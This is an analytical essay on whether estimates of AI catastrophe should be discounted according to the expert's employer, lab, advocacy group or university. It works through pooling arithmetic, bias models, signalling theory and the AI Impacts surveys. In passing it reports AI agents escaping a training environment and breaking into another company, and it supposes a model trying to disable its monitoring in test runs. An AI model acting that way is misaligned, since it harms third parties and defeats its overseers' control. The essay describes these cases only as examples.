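# Whether to discount AI risk judgments by the expert's institutional affiliation

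## The dispute over experts' employers, and the terms it uses

Most people who publish estimates of the danger from advanced AI work for companies that build it, groups that campaign about it, or universities. Anyone who relies on those estimates has to decide whether to treat an estimate differently because of its author's employer. An expert's *affiliation* is the organisation that employs or funds them, or in which they hold equity, now or recently. A *risk judgment* is an expert's stated view, often a probability, of how likely AI is to cause a given harm. To *discount* a risk judgment is to adjust it because of its author's affiliation, which can mean anything from printing a label to refusing to hear the author.

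The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Within hours, people who still worked at the labs publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that concern generally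 rises with seniority, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). By the end of the month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation and independent tests of models before release.

Critics of the labs answered with two charges. One is that lab staff exaggerate the danger, either to sell products and shares or to bring about regulation that only large companies can afford. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help sales because buyers will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also manage their email. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Neither argument depends on the staff lying. Serazio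 thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The regulatory version appears in Ough (2026), *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, along with a description of the affair as a "psy op" by Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists the motives that critics attribute to the labs and rejects all of them.

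The other charge is that lab staff play down the danger so they can keep building. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear elsewhere. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of painting a rosy picture while believing there is a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe.

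A single statement can attract both charges. When a lab warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. Readers will want to revise a lab employee's estimate down if they accept the charge of exaggeration, or up if they accept the charge of understatement.

### Who gives the estimates, and who uses them

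Lab employees are the group under most suspicion, and they disagree among themselves. In November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Advocacy groups, which campaign for particular policies on AI, disagree just as sharply. The book's companion site carries a call for world leaders to end the race because it could destroy civilisation. Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI, published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, in which Jones (2026) finds no evidence behind the extinction estimates and calls them self-promotion.

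Academics make up the third group. Five researchers at the University of Washington gave mixed answers in UW News' *Q&A* (2026). Chirag Shah partly agreed with colleagues who think the labs are spreading fear as a distraction, but he also took the security threat seriously. Ryan Calo found the timing of the labs' disclosures a little suspicious. Academics have their own interests in grants, reputations and sometimes organisations they have founded. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, now runs LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

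Many experts belong to more than one group, so the definition of affiliation includes equity and recent employers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock there vested but still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation. A survey that records only "current employer" would have classified Christiano differently each time.

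Three kinds of people use these experts' estimates, each for a different decision. Forecast aggregators combine many people's probabilities into one figure, so they must decide how much weight to give each person. They worry especially about *group bias*, an error that members of one affiliation share, so asking more of them does not average it out. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes an example from forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Optimists about the speed of progress are more likely to become researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. This skews a pooled forecast only when AGI researchers also supply far more than their share of the predictions, as they did in AI Impacts' collection. One remedy is to include *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate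 forecasts, though they earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions.

Policymakers have to decide whether to act on a warning that nobody can yet check, and whom to call as a witness or seat on an advisory panel. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a briefing for senators on AI's dangers, and Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of outpacing China, called the risks frightening. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning. For most legislators, separating a lab's estimate of the danger from the remedy it proposes matters more than knowing whether the probability is 8% or 12%. A company could give an honest probability and still favour the rules that suit it best. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to want to set the terms of their own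 safety rules.

Funders decide how much to spend on AI risk compared with other causes, and which applicants to fund. An applicant who reports a high risk is often asking for money to reduce it. The funder may have a stake too. Parker Thayer, a researcher quoted by Ough, pointed out that two large sources of money for AI safety advocacy draw on the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. Ough writes that both men would say they invested to steer the company.

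### What the estimates are about

People in the dispute often mix up three subjects. The gravest is the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. The second is nearer harms, which present systems already cause or soon could, such as hacking, surveillance and deaths in war. The third is how fast AI capabilities will advance, which is a forecast about technology rather than harm.

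Even estimates of the worst outcomes often refer to different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% and Amodei's 25%. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, Hinton's is for extinction with no date given, and Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios adds that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so some of these figures may not have been calculated.

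An expert can consider one AI risk unlikely and still be alarmed about another. Franziska Roesner, one of the University of Washington researchers, sets aside the idea of a runaway AI. She was still somewhat alarmed when OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, because the labs seemed to be running complex systems without standard safeguards or audits. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the prospect of AI far beyond human ability but still calls for intervention against the labs because of their reckless experiments. Sorting experts into "worried" and "unworried" by their extinction estimates would misclassify both.

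An extinction estimate also usually includes a forecast of capabilities. Christiano's warning in September was conditional. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment. Suppose two experts agree that superintelligence, once built, would carry a 30% chance of extinction, but one gives it a 60% chance of being built within the decade and the other gives it 10%. If they count no other route to extinction and assume it would follow without delay, their estimates of extinction within the decade are 18% and 3%, although they disagree only about the speed of engineering.

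The objects matter for discounting because an employer's interest can bias judgments about each one differently. Serazio's argument applies most directly to capabilities, since a lab gains when investors and customers think its product is powerful. With nearer harms, the suspicion is instead that a lab understates them. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, including military systems that already kill people. Someone who believed both critics would adjust a lab's capability claims down and its account of present harms up, but would still not know which way to adjust its extinction estimate.

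### Four links between an employer and a judgment

Lab employees, advocates and academics could give different answers for four reasons, and the same person can be subject to all of them.

A *selection effect* is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain views join, stay in or leave an organisation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says the risk that AI companies are imposing on society prompted the move to METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. When the more worried staff leave, the average worry among those who stay falls, even though nobody has changed their mind.

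An *incentive effect* is a change in a person's beliefs caused by pay, equity, status or colleagues. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for years through motivated reasoning, so he could keep doing the work he loved. He was an academic during those years, so the effect can occur without a salary from a lab.

A *reporting filter* is a gap between what a person believes and what they say in public. Contracts, company policy or prudence can produce one. Coxon's remark about executives who soften their words for the press describes such a gap.

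*Inside information* is knowledge that outsiders lack about unreleased models, internal tests or company conduct. Axios notes that lab staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data for later models months ahead. Unlike the other links, this one is a reason to listen more closely to lab employees.

Two further terms come from law and professional ethics. A *conflict of interest* is a secondary interest, such as money or reputation, that could influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. An outsider can establish a conflict of interest from a contract or a list of shareholders, but this does not prove an incentive effect, which is a change in what the person believes. A *statement against interest* is a claim that puts its speaker at a disadvantage, and listeners often find such claims more credible because of this. Coxon appealed to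 this idea when he said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had left before his stock vested. Drake Thomas, who remains at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. This is somewhat weaker evidence than an actual sacrifice because he has only offered to make one.

### What "discount" can mean

The adjustments available to an aggregator, policymaker or funder range from very mild to severe. In an invented example that shows how they differ, a lab employee puts the probability of some AI catastrophe at 20% and an academic puts it at 5%. To get a single figure, a user averages the two in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Averaging or shifting probabilities on this scale always gives a result between 0 and 1. The estimates become −1.39 and −2.94, and their average, −2.17, converts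 back to 10.3%.

| Adjustment, from mildest to strongest | What the user does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label the affiliation | Prints the employer beside each estimate | 10.3% |
| Report groups separately | Gives one figure per group and no pooled figure | 20% and 5% |
| Widen the uncertainty | Allows the lab employee's odds to be wrong by a factor of three either way | 20% becomes a range of about 8% to 43%; the pooled middle stays at 10.3% |
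| Lower the weight | Counts the lab employee half as much as the academic | 8.1% |
| Shift the number | Halves the lab employee's odds, or doubles them | 7.5%, or 14.0% |
| Deny a vote | Hears the lab employee's evidence but leaves the estimate out | 5%, unless the evidence moves the academic |
| Exclude | Neither hears nor counts the lab employee | 5% |

Only some of these adjustments lower the risk estimate, though readers may assume they all do because "discount" ordinarily means making a number smaller. Giving an expert less weight moves the pooled figure towards the other experts' estimates. If the lab employee had said 5% and the academic 20%, giving the lab employee half weight would have raised the result from 10.3% to about 13%. Shifting an estimate requires a direction, and the two charges against lab staff imply opposite ones. Widening the range leaves its middle where it was.

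Advice to "discount what the labs say" therefore gives an aggregator very little guidance unless it specifies the discount's form, its size and, for a shift, its direction. It should also specify the object of judgment and whether former employees and shareholders count as "the labs". Two aggregators following the bare advice could publish 7.5% and 14.0% from the same pair of answers if one halved the lab employee's odds for fear of hype and the other doubled them for fear of a cover-up.

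## What an expert's employer can and cannot show: the reasoning and the arithmetic

Some people reject every form of discount on principle, because they think an estimate should be judged by its evidence and that where its author works has no bearing on whether it is true. In logic textbooks, an argument that attacks a claim by pointing to its author's job, wealth or relationships is called a *circumstantial ad hominem*. Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* classes the fallacious versions as a kind of *genetic fallacy*, the error of judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. Anyone who dismisses a 10% estimate because its author owns shares in a lab or runs a campaign seems to make this mistake.

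The objection is correct that a stake in the answer cannot make the answer wrong, but listeners may still consider the stake. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, illustrates the difference with a parent who smokes but tells a child not to. The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that the case against smoking is worthless, since the parent may have good medical evidence. The charge that the labs are hypocritical because they warn of catastrophe and keep building has the same form. It is a reason to ask whether they believe the warning, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

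Walton's test for such attacks is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false, or only that the speaker deserves "a reduced weight of credibility" given all the other evidence. Giving an expert less weight easily passes this test, but excluding the expert is harder to defend. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) discusses attacks of this stronger kind, which treat someone's personal situation as making it inappropriate for them to hold a particular view. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious bias can make a personal attack effective even on people who recognise it as irrelevant. A user who means to apply a small discount may therefore apply a large one, which is a good reason to fix the size of the discount before seeing the estimates.

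The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that someone outside a field can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and past record. Goldman says an outsider should trust the unbiased expert more if there is excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing. The AI dispute rarely meets those conditions, because lab staff, advocates and academics all have something to gain or lose from the answer. Even when both sides have interests, Goldman treats them as legitimate evidence if one side's are appreciably stronger.

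Experts' advice can also match their interests for several reasons. Cornelia Dean, a science writer, gives the example of men with prostate cancer, who often find that surgeons recommend an operation and radiologists recommend radiation. Surgeons may be influenced by the money they earn from operations. People who believe in surgery may also be more likely to become surgeons, and surgeons know more about what surgery can do. The first two causes are reasons for caution and the third is a reason to listen, but the patient sees the same recommendation in each case.

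### Arguments that a listener can check

The better a listener can check an expert's argument, the less the expert's interests matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading advocate of halting AI development, explained why in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), an essay on probability. His example is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it is night should not change this figure. In Yudkowsky's terms, the sprinkler *screens off* the night.

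Expert opinion works similarly. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence leads experts to believe it. A listener who hears only the belief has to work backwards to the evidence, so they need to know how reliable the expert is, and the employer is relevant to that. If the listener has all the evidence and can follow it, they no longer need to know how reliable the expert is or who employs them.

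Suppose a lab employee who owns shares in the company reports that a new model tried to disable its monitoring in 12 of 100 test runs. Outsiders who have only the employee's word may reasonably wonder whether the lab wants the number to look small or wants to advertise how powerful the model is. The lab then gives the test to an outside evaluator, who reruns it and counts 11 attempts in 100. After that, outsiders learn almost nothing more about the number from knowing that the employee owns shares.

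The same employee's 10% estimate of catastrophe is harder to check. It might be the product of three judgments: a 50% chance that developers build a sufficiently powerful system, a 40% chance that it has harmful goals, and a 50% chance that nobody can contain it. If published experiments persuade a listener that the second figure should be 20%, the estimate falls to 5%, whoever made it originally. The listener still has to take the other two figures on trust, so the employer still matters for them. Discounting the whole estimate would also discount the figure that the listener has already corrected.

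Yudkowsky accepts that screening off is never complete, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. A reader of the essay replied that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Interests can also affect which evidence reaches the listener. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, distinguishes models in which speakers can say anything from models of "verifiable disclosure", in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. A lab that releases accurate logs of one test fits the second kind, and checking those logs would not reveal five other tests it withheld. An advocacy group can choose its examples in the same way.

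For outsiders who cannot follow the technical evidence, Goldman suggests a check, though a weaker one, of whether one expert keeps answering the other's objections while their own go unanswered. This is some evidence of greater expertise, though polished debaters can fake it. When an expert publishes only a percentage, neither this check nor the stronger one is possible, and affiliation matters most.

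### Separating bias from noise

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine clinical studies of uneven quality. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe a family of methods that treat each study's result as the truth plus bias terms, with random error on top. Applied to risk judgments on the log-odds scale, the model is:

report = truth + group bias + individual error

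Individual error shrinks as an aggregator averages more people, while group bias stays.

The right correction depends on how much the aggregator knows about the bias. If lab employees were known to report 0.5 too low in log-odds, the aggregator would add 0.5 to each of their answers, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65 and turns 10% into 15.5%. If the bias were equally likely to go in either direction, the average correction would be zero, but the report should still get less weight because the uncertainty makes it less informative. Usually, a bias has a probable direction but an uncertain size. For that case, *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) shifts the estimate and widens its range.

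Turner and colleagues tried this on eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Most of the biases were matters of judgment, so they asked assessors to mark a plausible range for each. Adjusting for the biases moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, the square of the standard deviation. The correction mainly showed that the original analysis had understated the uncertainty. Turner and colleagues also warn against simply weighting studies by a quality score, because a score doesn't reflect the direction of a bias.

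Their method separates two problems that are easy to confuse in the AI dispute. A study has an *internal* bias if it answers its own question wrongly, and an *external* bias if it answers a different question from the user's. An estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years and an estimate of the chance of things going very badly at any time answer different questions, so the difference between them is partly external. A user who attributed the whole gap to the experts' employers would be correcting for affiliation when at least some of the gap comes from the questions.

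Medicine has data on how large such biases tend to be. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines evidence from past collections of trials with expert opinion about the trial in question. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of extinction, since there are no past outcomes to score. The bias figures in the next example are therefore assumptions, and a real aggregator would have to assume them too.

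### A worked panel

Suppose a hypothetical panel has three large groups. The typical lab employee puts the risk at 10%, the typical academic at 5% and the typical advocate at 25%. In log-odds these are −2.20, −2.94 and −1.10. Equal weights give an average of −2.08, or about 11%.

Now suppose the aggregator thinks the labs' and advocates' biases each have a standard deviation of 1, and the academics' bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. A standard deviation of 1 means a group's odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. The usual method weights each group by one divided by its variance, which gives the most precise average when the errors are independent. The academics' variance is 0.25 and the other two groups' variances are 1, so the academics get a weight of 4 and the others get 1 each, and the pooled figure falls to 7.5%.

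The aggregator may still worry that lab employees exaggerate or understate the risk. Because the lab group has just one sixth of the weight, shifting its figure by 0.5 in either direction moves the pooled figure only to 6.9% or 8.1%. With equal weights, the same shifts would give 9.6% or 12.9%. Once an aggregator has lowered a group's weight for possible bias, the direction of that bias matters much less.

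The calculation so far has ignored inside information. If missing information adds a variance of 0.25 to the lab employees' error and 1 to everyone else's, the totals become 1.25 for the lab employees, 1.25 for the academics and 2 for the advocates. Lab employees and academics now get the same weight, because the lab employees' extra knowledge makes up for their greater bias. The pooled figure rises to 9.8%.

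| What the aggregator assumes | Weights: lab, academic, advocate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All groups equally reliable | 1, 1, 1 | 11.1% |
| Group bias only | 1, 4, 1 | 7.5% |
| Group bias, lab figure shifted down by 0.5 | 1, 4, 1 | 6.9% |
| Group bias, lab figure shifted up by 0.5 | 1, 4, 1 | 8.1% |
| Group bias and missing information | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 9.8% |
| The same, with the labs left out | 0, 0.8, 0.5 | 9.7% |

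In the last row, removing the lab employees changes the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because their estimate was already close to the pooled figure. A group's weight matters only when its answer is far from everyone else's. In this panel, the important choice is how to weigh academics against advocates, even though the public argument is mostly about the labs.

That choice depends heavily on the assumed biases. If the aggregator gave the advocates the small bias of 0.5 and both other groups the larger bias of 1, and left out missing information, the result would be about 17%. The formula makes the aggregator's opinion of each group explicit but doesn't justify it. Even if every assumption in the row that gives 9.8% is correct, the 95% range runs from about 3% to 30%.

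### When people sort themselves into groups

The panel calculation treats any difference between groups as possible error, but selection can produce large differences without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that among people who know about AI, estimates of the risk centre on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. About two thirds of them would then put the risk between 1.2% and 19%. Suppose also that the less worried half take jobs at labs and the rest join advocacy groups.

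The average member of each half lies about 1.2 from the centre, so lab employees average 1.6% and advocates average 15%. Nobody in this example changed their mind after taking the job, though an observer might conclude from the ninefold gap that salaries had made the lab staff complacent or that campaigning had made the advocates alarmist. AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as a probable upper limit on selection bias. Here, each group's selection bias is about 1.2, or half the gap.

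Averaging the two groups in log-odds restores the original 5%, but discounting only one of them introduces an error. Counting the lab employees at half weight because of their salaries raises the result to 7.3%, while counting the advocates at half weight because of their commitment to a cause lowers it to 3.4%.

This remedy depends on the size of the groups. If only the most worried tenth had joined advocacy groups, those advocates would average 42% and everyone else 3.8%. Giving the two groups equal weight would produce 14.5%. To get back to 5%, the aggregator would have to weight each person equally, which would give advocates one tenth of the total weight. Panels that reserve equal numbers of seats for each side of a dispute can go wrong in this way, as can surveys that reach one group much more easily than another.

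The calculation also assumes that people who worry more and people who worry less are equally good judges. But if the risk is high and some people recognise the signs sooner, those people will be the first to leave other careers and work on it. In that case, their estimates will be above average because they are better informed, and correcting for their selection would discard the most useful information in the sample.

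Both readings predict that worried people will be concentrated in organisations that work on the danger. The second needs the further assumption that worried people have better evidence than unworried people, who may have real evidence too. Someone who believed this might give advocates three times the weight of lab employees in the example with equal halves, which would raise the result from 5% to 8.7%. Someone who thought the lab employees had seen better reasons for calm could reverse the weights and get 2.8%.

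The same ambiguity affects forecasts of AI capabilities. AI Impacts says expertise is hard to rule out as the reason AGI researchers give earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes a similar point about company leaders. They are selected to be bullish and have reason to hype their work, but they also see more of the next generation of systems than anyone else, so the article advises against dismissing their views entirely.

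Evidence on timing could help to separate the two readings. If early worriers made specific predictions that others rejected and later had to accept, that would suggest the worriers noticed something. It would also help to know whether neutral people who study the worriers' evidence move towards their view without first joining their social circle. A difference in average estimates cannot settle the question, even in a very large survey.

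### Why more experts do not cure a shared error

Goldman shows with probability theory that a long list of signatories may be no stronger evidence than one signature. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A listener who began at even odds should move to 80% confidence on hearing the endorsement. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. But a colleague who repeats the first expert's opinion nine times out of ten, whether or not it is correct, would leave it at 80%. A colleague who checks the reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when the first expert is right and 60% of the time when the first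 expert is wrong, would raise it to 86% by agreeing.

For numerical estimates there is a simple formula. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, ten experts count as 3.6, a hundred count as 4.8, and a thousand count as just under 5. No number of extra experts can raise the total above 1/*r*, which here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem in general and likewise found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler add that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly.

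In the earlier model, the correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from group bias. If the standard deviation is 1 for individual errors and 0.5 for the group's bias, the correlation is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.2. If both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.5, and a hundred people from that group count as about two. Three people from three groups with independent biases would count for more than those hundred colleagues.

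The groups may not be independent either. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Goldman thinks this is very common, since people in one field usually learn from the same few leading figures. Many lab safety researchers and advocates have read the same books and know the same people. If the biases of labs and advocates in the worked panel had a correlation of 0.5, their combined weight would fall from 2 to 1.33, and the estimate based on group bias from 7.5% to 6.8%. Academics can share errors too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its findings to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

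### What interested advisers can credibly say

The calculations above assume that people report what they believe, even if their beliefs are biased. But an adviser may instead say what they think will influence the decision. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome. The expert faces no direct penalty for anything they say, and the decision-maker knows that their aims differ. Crawford and Sobel prove that the expert will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies.

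In a simple version, the danger from AI can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A legislator wants the strictness of regulation to match the danger. An adviser from an advocacy group knows the danger exactly and would prefer rules that are 0.1 stricter. If the legislator believed every number, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The legislator would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the adviser a reason to add more. The legislator can never trust the adviser's exact figures, but can believe the adviser's report that the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3).

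The line falls there because the legislator responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point "low" gives the adviser a better result, and above it "high" does, so the adviser has no reason to lie. An adviser who preferred rules only 0.02 stricter could distinguish five levels of danger. If the preference were 0.25 or more, the advice would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that advice can convey more when the two parties' aims are closer.

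For a lab adviser who wants rules 0.1 looser, the line is at 0.7. This adviser's "high" means the danger is between 0.7 and 1, while the advocate's "high" means it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The advocate's "low" is as precise as the lab adviser's "high", since it limits the danger to below 0.3. Each adviser's message is more informative when it goes against the adviser's own preference.

This result depends on the legislator knowing which way each adviser leans. If alarming statements help a lab to raise money or win favourable rules, the lab's adviser leans the same way as the advocate, and the adviser's "high" is just as vague as the advocate's. People who accept the model but disagree about the labs' motives will disagree about how informative a lab's warning is.

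By the same reasoning, the extra weight a statement against interest deserves depends on how much more often people who believe it would make it than people who do not. Suppose that 20% of worried lab employees would warn the public, despite the risk to their careers, and that only 1% of unworried ones would. A warning is then twenty times more likely from a worried employee, and a listener who began at even odds should be 95% confident that the employee is sincerely worried. For advocates the figures might be 90% and 45%, since warnings are part of the job. An advocate's warning is then only twice as likely from someone worried, and the same listener should be 67% confident. If the rewards of publicity led 10% of unworried lab employees to warn the public too, a lab employee's warning would be worth no more than an advocate's.

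The speaker therefore has to lose something real, and the loss has to be larger than whatever they gain in attention, status or a new job. It also helps if listeners can see the loss. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that experts can sometimes communicate more if they can "burn money", meaning give up something valuable where others can observe it. An employee who forfeits shares before speaking has done this. Academics and advocates can also lose something by what they say, for example when a researcher with a grant to study catastrophic risk concludes that the risk is small, or when the head of a campaign lowers a published estimate.

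Even when an expert makes a large personal sacrifice to speak out, the statement is mainly evidence of what the expert believes. It removes doubts about honesty but not about group bias, since someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. The number of people who could have spoken matters too. If one employee in a thousand would resign over an extreme view, a company with 3,000 staff should expect about three such resignations, whatever the actual danger. A listener who hears about those three therefore also needs to know what the other 2,997 employees think.

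## Surveys of AI experts compared by employer

A survey can show what an outspoken employee's colleagues think. To compare employers, a reader needs to know whether the researchers recorded where people worked, whether everyone answered the same question, and who did not reply. Most surveys of AI experts are weak on at least one of these points, and nearly all reach very few people at frontier labs.

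### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the four. The team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, found 18,459 working email addresses, and offered participants $50. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

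Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run results for humanity. The median share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. In the second, they estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned three versions of this question. The median was 5% for both the version with no date and the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version in which the catastrophe happens because humans cannot control advanced AI.

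These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the wording is the likely reason why one median was double the others. Wording alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between lab employees and academics in the earlier worked panel.

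The 2023 round offers little evidence about employers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace reports that people in industry and people in academia both had medians of at least 5%. This doesn't show whether the groups differed, since one median could be 5% and the other 10%. Grace and colleagues also looked for links between people's backgrounds and their expectations about human-level AI, and found no significant difference for most backgrounds. The exceptions they name are gender and region. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

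That list does not include employer, which is weak evidence that employer matters little. Grace and colleagues took a random sample of 369 respondents and looked up whether each worked in industry or academia. If 50 of them worked in industry and individual estimates had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, a comparison of the two groups would usually have detected a doubling of the odds but would probably have missed a difference of 5% versus 7%.

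The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. In the full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Whether worried researchers were likelier to reply

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and critics soon questioned it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. If the 85% who did not respond all put the risk below 1%, the true median would be below 1%, whatever the other 15% answered.

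Surveys could also be biased the other way, because they may contain too many optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also notes this problem. Optimists might expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be dangerous.

Grace gives several answers to the charge that the survey over-represents alarmed experts. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people did not know to expect a question about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the second question about extinction. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, both of which are also 5%. This calculation accounts for people who quit in annoyance,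 but not for those who never started.

A better test is to look only at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Grace asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the highest answer, "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5%. The headline figure therefore does not seem to be explained by enthusiasts being more eager to take part.

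The test works less well for opponents of the topic. A researcher with no strong views might answer for $50, while one who thinks talk of extinction is harmful nonsense might refuse. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is. The unchanged median shows that the 5% estimate does not depend on people with a special interest, but people who had barely considered the risk may have had little evidence for their answers, so it is unclear how much those answers are worth.

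Grace and colleagues compared the 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded and found that industry staff were only 61% as common among the respondents. This probably had little effect on the overall result. If a fifth of the non-respondents worked in industry, industry staff would make up about 12% of respondents but 19% of everyone invited. If they typically put the odds of catastrophe 2.7 times higher than academics did, correcting for the shortage would raise an average estimate from 5% to 5.3%. If they put the odds 2.7 times lower, the average would fall to 4.7%. The shortage matters more for estimating what industry staff themselves think.

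### Asking for a main worry instead of a probability

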